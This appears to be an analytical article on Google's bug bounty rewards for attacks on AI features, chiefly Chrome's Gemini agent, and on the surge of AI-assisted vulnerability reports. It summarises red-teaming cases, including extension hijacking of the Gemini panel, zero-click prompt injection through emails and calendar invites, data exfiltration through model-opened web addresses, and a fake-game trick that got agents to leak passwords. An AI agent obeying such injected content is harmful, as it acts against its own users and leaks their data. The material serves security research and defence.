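| An attack changes a victim's data through the Gemini app or AI features in Search | AI VRP |
| A typed prompt reveals a Chrome AI feature's system prompt or gives access to Google's servers | Abuse VRP or Google VRP, according to Chromium |
| The model gives an odd, offensive or unsafe answer | Product feedback, with no reward |

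A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Chromium advises researchers to report some system prompt leaks to the Abuse VRP, but this advice appears to predate the AI VRP, which has since taken over reports of AI-related abuse. Researchers who find such a leak should probably try the AI VRP first.

### How the prices compare

The AI VRP's highest base reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product. Google can raise it with multipliers to as much as $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The closest comparisons with the Chrome agent are:

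| What the researcher demonstrates | Program | Maximum reward | Date of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the Chrome agent's security boundaries | Chrome VRP | $20,000 | December 2025 |
| Site Isolation bypass | Chrome VRP | $30,000 | Early 2025 |
| Full chain of exploits against the browser | Chrome VRP | $250,000 | April 2026 |
| Rogue action in a flagship AI product | AI VRP | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | October 2025 |
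| Rogue action in a standard AI product | AI VRP | $15,000 before multipliers | October 2025 |
| Data theft from a flagship or standard AI product | AI VRP | $15,000 before multipliers | October 2025 |
| Data theft from another AI product | AI VRP | $10,000 before multipliers | October 2025 |

Parker compared a compromised, unrestricted agent to a Site Isolation bypass, yet Google had offered 50% more for an actual bypass. This may be because a bypass can threaten people who merely visit a malicious page, while an attack on the agent needs a victim who is using it. Google may also have expected more reports about the agent, since a prompt injection takes less specialised knowledge to write.

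The gap to a full exploit chain is much larger. Such a chain combines several flaws so that a web page can break out of the browser's sandbox and run code on the victim's computer. The attacker can then reach files and programs outside the browser, even if the victim doesn't use an agent. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Google paid the full $250,000 to the security company XBOW for a chain built in six days with the help of an OpenAI model.

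### The price changes of April and October 2026

In April 2026 Google cut many of the Chrome VRP's standard rewards, as AI tools were producing a surge of vulnerability reports. The base reward for a memory-safety flaw became $500, the same as when the program began in 2010. Google would multiply it according to how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Researchers pointed out that some rewards were now a tenth of what they had been, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

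Google also began phasing out bonuses it had introduced the year before for demonstrating code execution or arbitrary memory reads and writes. It asked for shorter reports containing little more than a working demonstration, because its own tools could now explain flaws and suggest fixes. The maximum for a full exploit chain stayed at $250,000. TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* adds that researchers could earn a bonus of up to $250,128 for defeating MiraclePtr, a Chrome defence against misuse of memory that a program has already released.

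The cuts don't seem to have affected rewards for attacks on the agent. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes a notice in which Google said it was reducing "some" amounts and had published new values and categories on its rules pages. SecurityWeek's account of the changes doesn't mention the AI categories. On 4 August, more than three months later, Berschadski was still advertising up to $20,000 for verified breaches of the agent's security boundaries. Google therefore kept the maximum, although it could have changed the smaller rewards.

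On 13 October Google raised some rewards again. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, rightly calls the reversal partial. The base reward for memory corruption rose to $2,000, and the maximum for a controlled write, in which the attacker chooses what goes into memory, became $20,000. In early 2025 a controlled write outside the sandbox could earn up to $90,000.

Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that Google also introduced a flat $2,000 reward for medium-severity flaws that don't involve memory safety, and up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs. Google restored a $2,000 bonus for researchers who build fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to software to find flaws. The new rewards applied to reports submitted after 30 April that were still waiting for a decision.

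October's "up to $20,000" for high-impact bugs is separate from the $20,000 that Google had offered for breaches of the agent since December 2025. Gangwar doesn't mention the AI categories, so the matching figures are no evidence that Google raised, lowered or merged the agent's rewards. If the agent's ceiling stayed the same, hijacking the agent became relatively more attractive during 2026, because a researcher could now earn as much for it as for a controlled write in one of the browser's most privileged processes. A year earlier, such a write had been worth several times more.

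## Bug bounties as a way of red-teaming AI

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Google already red-teams Chrome's agent with its own automated attacks, so the bounty is useful mainly if outsiders find weaknesses those attacks miss.

### Google's automated attacks

Google starts with a varied set of attacks that security researchers wrote. According to Parker, language models then expand the set, using a technique that Google adapted for browser agents. The system generates malicious sites in a sandbox and tests whether they can derail the agent. The main result is

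attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks.

Engineers can compare the percentage of attacks that succeed before and after each change to the agent. Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes quickly.

Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and ads, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as unauthorized payments and stolen credentials. These priorities are sensible, but a set of test attacks that grows out of known ones will probably be better at covering variations on them than at discovering a new kind.

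The rate also depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. Google trains Gemini on known attacks, and if some of those attacks remain in the tests, the rate could fall faster than the real risk. Even if the set were representative, 2% would be an average, and an attacker who finds one of the 20 successful attacks can use it repeatedly.

Google hasn't published how often prompt-injection attacks on Gemini in Chrome succeed. Anthropic did publish a rate for its own browser agent. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (Edwards, 2025) reported that attacks in the company's tests tricked the agent into harmful actions nearly a quarter of the time. That figure is more than a year old and is for a different product, so it doesn't show how vulnerable Chrome is today. But it gave people a rough idea of the risk before they installed the agent.

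### What a bounty measures

In a bug bounty, attackers choose their own methods and don't have to share Google's view of which attacks matter most. They work on the product that people use. They earn nothing for failed attempts, so they have a reason to keep revising an attack until it works.

A bounty can therefore show that an attack exists, but it can't show how often attacks succeed, because Google sees the reports and not the failures. Suppose that each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that *n* independent attempts all fail. The highest value of *p* that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level satisfies

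(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 300 attempts in a row fail, the success rate is probably below 1%. Google can make this kind of estimate from its automated tests, where it knows the number of attempts. A month without a bounty report could mean that thousands of attempts failed or that nobody tried.

Hacking contests reveal a little more than bug bounties do. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists failures alongside successes. On the first day the organisers awarded $523,000 for 24 previously unknown flaws. They also recorded that a researcher from Viettel Cyber Security couldn't get an exploit of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work in the time allowed. One failed attempt is weak evidence that Codex is secure, but the public at least knows that someone tried. A contest for browser agents could go further by giving every entrant the same tasks and number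 of attempts, then publishing the success rate.

Google wanted its AI Vulnerability Reward Program to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse. When it launched the program, it said that a reward program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as SecurityWeek reports.

### What Google has received and paid

In its first year of AI bounties, Google received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000. One in six reports led to "key improvements", or about 25 improvements at roughly $2,200 each. That is cheap for security research, although Google didn't say how large an improvement had to be to count.

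Google also runs live hacking events, called bugSWAT, to which it invites selected researchers. One event for language-model products paid more than the regular AI bounty had paid in its first year. Google's reviews of 2024 and 2025 give these figures:

| Program or event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of AI bounties | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
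| Live event for language-model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| AI event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Cloud event in Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1.6 million | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas event, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City event on AI, Android and Cloud, October 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |
| Chrome VRP, all of 2024 | 337 valid | $3.4 million | About $10,100 |

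*The averages are approximate, since several totals are minimums. The Chrome row counts only unique, valid security bugs, which raises its average.*

The Tokyo event paid about 15 times as much per report as the first year of AI bounties open to the public. Invited researchers probably submit fewer weak reports, and they spend several days on targets that Google has chosen. An event's total rewards can also rise after it ends. SecurityWeek reported $458,000 for the Mexico City event, and Google later reported $566,000 "to date".

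Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its programs in 2025. Its short review of the year gives no total for AI, and press accounts of the longer version disagree. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes over $890,000 to the AI VRP. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the AI VRP and $890,000 for all AI-related reports. TechRadar's version is more plausible because the AI VRP existed for only the last three months of the year. If the $890,000 includes rewards from the Tokyo event, a few days of invited hacking accounted for nearly half of it.

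Researchers earned just over $3.7 million in Chrome bug bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Neither Google's review nor press coverage lists rewards for Chrome's AI features separately, so it's unclear how much of this, if any, was for reports of attacks on Gemini.

### Published flaws in Gemini in Chrome

The best-documented flaw in Gemini in Chrome did not involve prompt injection. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious browser extension could take over the Gemini panel. (Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that it advertises as protection against such extensions.)

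Chrome lets extensions alter web traffic, which is how some ad blockers work. An extension could therefore inject code into the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, but the code gained no special access there. Chrome also loaded the same website inside the Gemini panel, where it gave the site access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. Chrome failed to stop extensions from altering the site in the panel, so injected code gained the same access.

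Unit 42 used an ordinary extension to turn on the camera and microphone without consent, access local files and take screenshots of other sites. The extension could also display a phishing page in the Gemini panel, which users had good reason to trust. The victim only had to install the extension and click the Gemini button.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, more than six weeks before Google announced the agent bounty, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. It was a conventional access-control error, rated high severity, and the attack didn't depend on how a model responded to particular wording. Engineers could reproduce it and fix it in code, whereas they can rarely fix prompt injections so completely.

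Malicious extensions have remained a problem. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a technique from September 2026 that could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. The three outcomes in Google's agent rules concern indirect prompt injection, so Google might judge an extension attack under its older categories.

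Researchers have also attacked Gemini in Chrome through content alone. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post could make five AI browsers act against their users. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists Gemini in Chrome among the five and says the victim never had to click anything. Social media posts were one of Google's testing priorities when it announced its defences. Parker did not mention email or calendar invitations, though Google may well test them.

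As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of Google paying a bounty for Zenity's attack or any other prompt injection against Gemini in Chrome. Google may still have paid some, because reports usually stay private for 14 weeks after a flaw is fixed, so reports of flaws fixed since the end of August would not yet be public.

### Unstable results, partial fixes and low pay

Variation between runs makes an injection hard to reproduce and a fix hard to check. If an attack works in one run out of ten, an engineer who repeats it 20 times after a fix has a 12% chance of seeing it fail every time even if the fix did nothing.

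According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome team searches for ordinary bugs by running its models over the code several times, partly because their output varies. Engineers could likewise ask researchers who report prompt injections for a success rate over a fixed number of runs. This would take more work than a single test, but a recording of one success can't show whether an attack works nearly always or almost never.

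A repair may also block one version of an attack and leave others open. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an example in Gemini's web-browsing tool, which is separate from Gemini in Chrome. Google had already restricted the use of images and ordinary links to steal data, but Tenable's researchers got Gemini to open a web address that contained the user's saved information and location, which sent both to the attacker's server.

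Chrome's check on model-written addresses is meant to block this route however the injection is worded. Tricks that change how the model understands its task are harder to block. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, describes a technique that the security company LayerX named BioShocking, which uses fake rules to make an agent treat a request for sensitive data as part of a game. All six AI browsing tools that LayerX tested leaked data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June 2026. A filter for LayerX's exact text would help little, because an attacker could invent a different game.

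A single report can still help against a whole class of attacks if engineers use it as a seed for automated testing. Language models could turn one game into hundreds of variants, and their success rate against a fix would show whether it worked on more than the original. Parker doesn't say whether Google does this with bounty reports, but the system he describes is well suited to it.

The $20,000 maximum may also be too low to attract the best researchers. In August 2025 Google awarded $250,000 for one escape from Chrome's sandbox (Cimpanu, 2025, *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*). Researchers at Calif earned $117,000 in Chrome rewards for three months of part-time work on a chain of five vulnerabilities, according to the company's *Journey to Root, Episode I*. Someone with those skills would need to find about six attacks on the agent, each earning the maximum reward, to make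 as much.

This comparison is a little unfair to Google, because an injection can take far less time to write than a browser exploit. Companies such as Zenity and LayerX also have reasons to attack AI browsers besides a bounty, since a striking demonstration brings publicity. That may be a problem, because a conference talk could be worth more to a security company than $20,000, and researchers who publish too early can lose the reward. The live events suggest that Google can attract experts by inviting them and paying more, so a dedicated event for Chrome's agent might achieve more than a modest rise in the maximum reward.

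If few reports arrive, Google could take this as a sign that the agent is secure. It drew a similar conclusion about Android in 2024, when submissions fell by 8% but the number of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities rose by 2%. Researchers told the company that Android's improved security had made their work harder. Their accounts were reasonable evidence, but the rise in serious flaws shows that there was still plenty to find.

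There is much less evidence about Chrome's agent. Google hasn't published how many reports it received. Many researchers probably couldn't have tested the agent even if they wanted the bounty, because Google released auto browse only to paying subscribers in some countries.

### The flood of AI-assisted reports

For ordinary bugs, by contrast, Google soon had too many reports. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports so far that year than in all of 2025, according to Google. An engineer typically needed 5 to 30 minutes to assess one security report, and sometimes longer. At that pace, a thousand reports would take roughly 80 to 500 hours.

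Google automated much of the work of processing bug reports. Its system filters out spam, duplicates and reports that don't clearly describe a Chrome vulnerability. It then looks for a working demonstration and tests the bug on the affected versions of Chrome. Finally, it adds details such as severity and assigns the bug to an engineer. Google estimates that the automation saves hundreds of hours a month.

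Google's own AI tools were also finding many more flaws, including a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome's code for over 13 years. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. It changed the bounty's terms that spring partly because it wanted outsiders to find bugs its own tools would miss.

Some outsiders used AI tools of their own. XBOW's exploit earned $250,000, the first full-chain reward of that size under the April 2026 rules. It chained three previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, its decoder for animated WebP images and its crash handler, and the victim only had to load a web page. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain.

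The six-day figure excludes a good deal of preparation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and spent two months on its first chain. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit. People chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine. When XBOW found that Google already knew about one flaw, it used a backup instead.

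The AI charges for the six days came to about $40,000, twice Google's maximum reward for an attack on Chrome's agent. But the same models can write prompt injections for much less, so the reward could still attract many automated attempts.

Many automated reports are worthless. In March 2026 Google warned of a surge in them that included invented and trivial bugs, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program, which had offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, adds that the program still accepts reports about supply-chain security, and that Google expects to give an update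 in early 2027 on the program's redesign.

The pause doesn't apply to the Chrome VRP, but Google encouraged researchers to try its other programs in the meantime, so some of the same automated reports may go to Chrome's engineers. They can fairly easily dismiss a false report of a memory flaw if the test file doesn't crash the browser. One failed test of a prompt injection is only weak evidence that the report is false, so many false reports about the agent could take much longer to clear.
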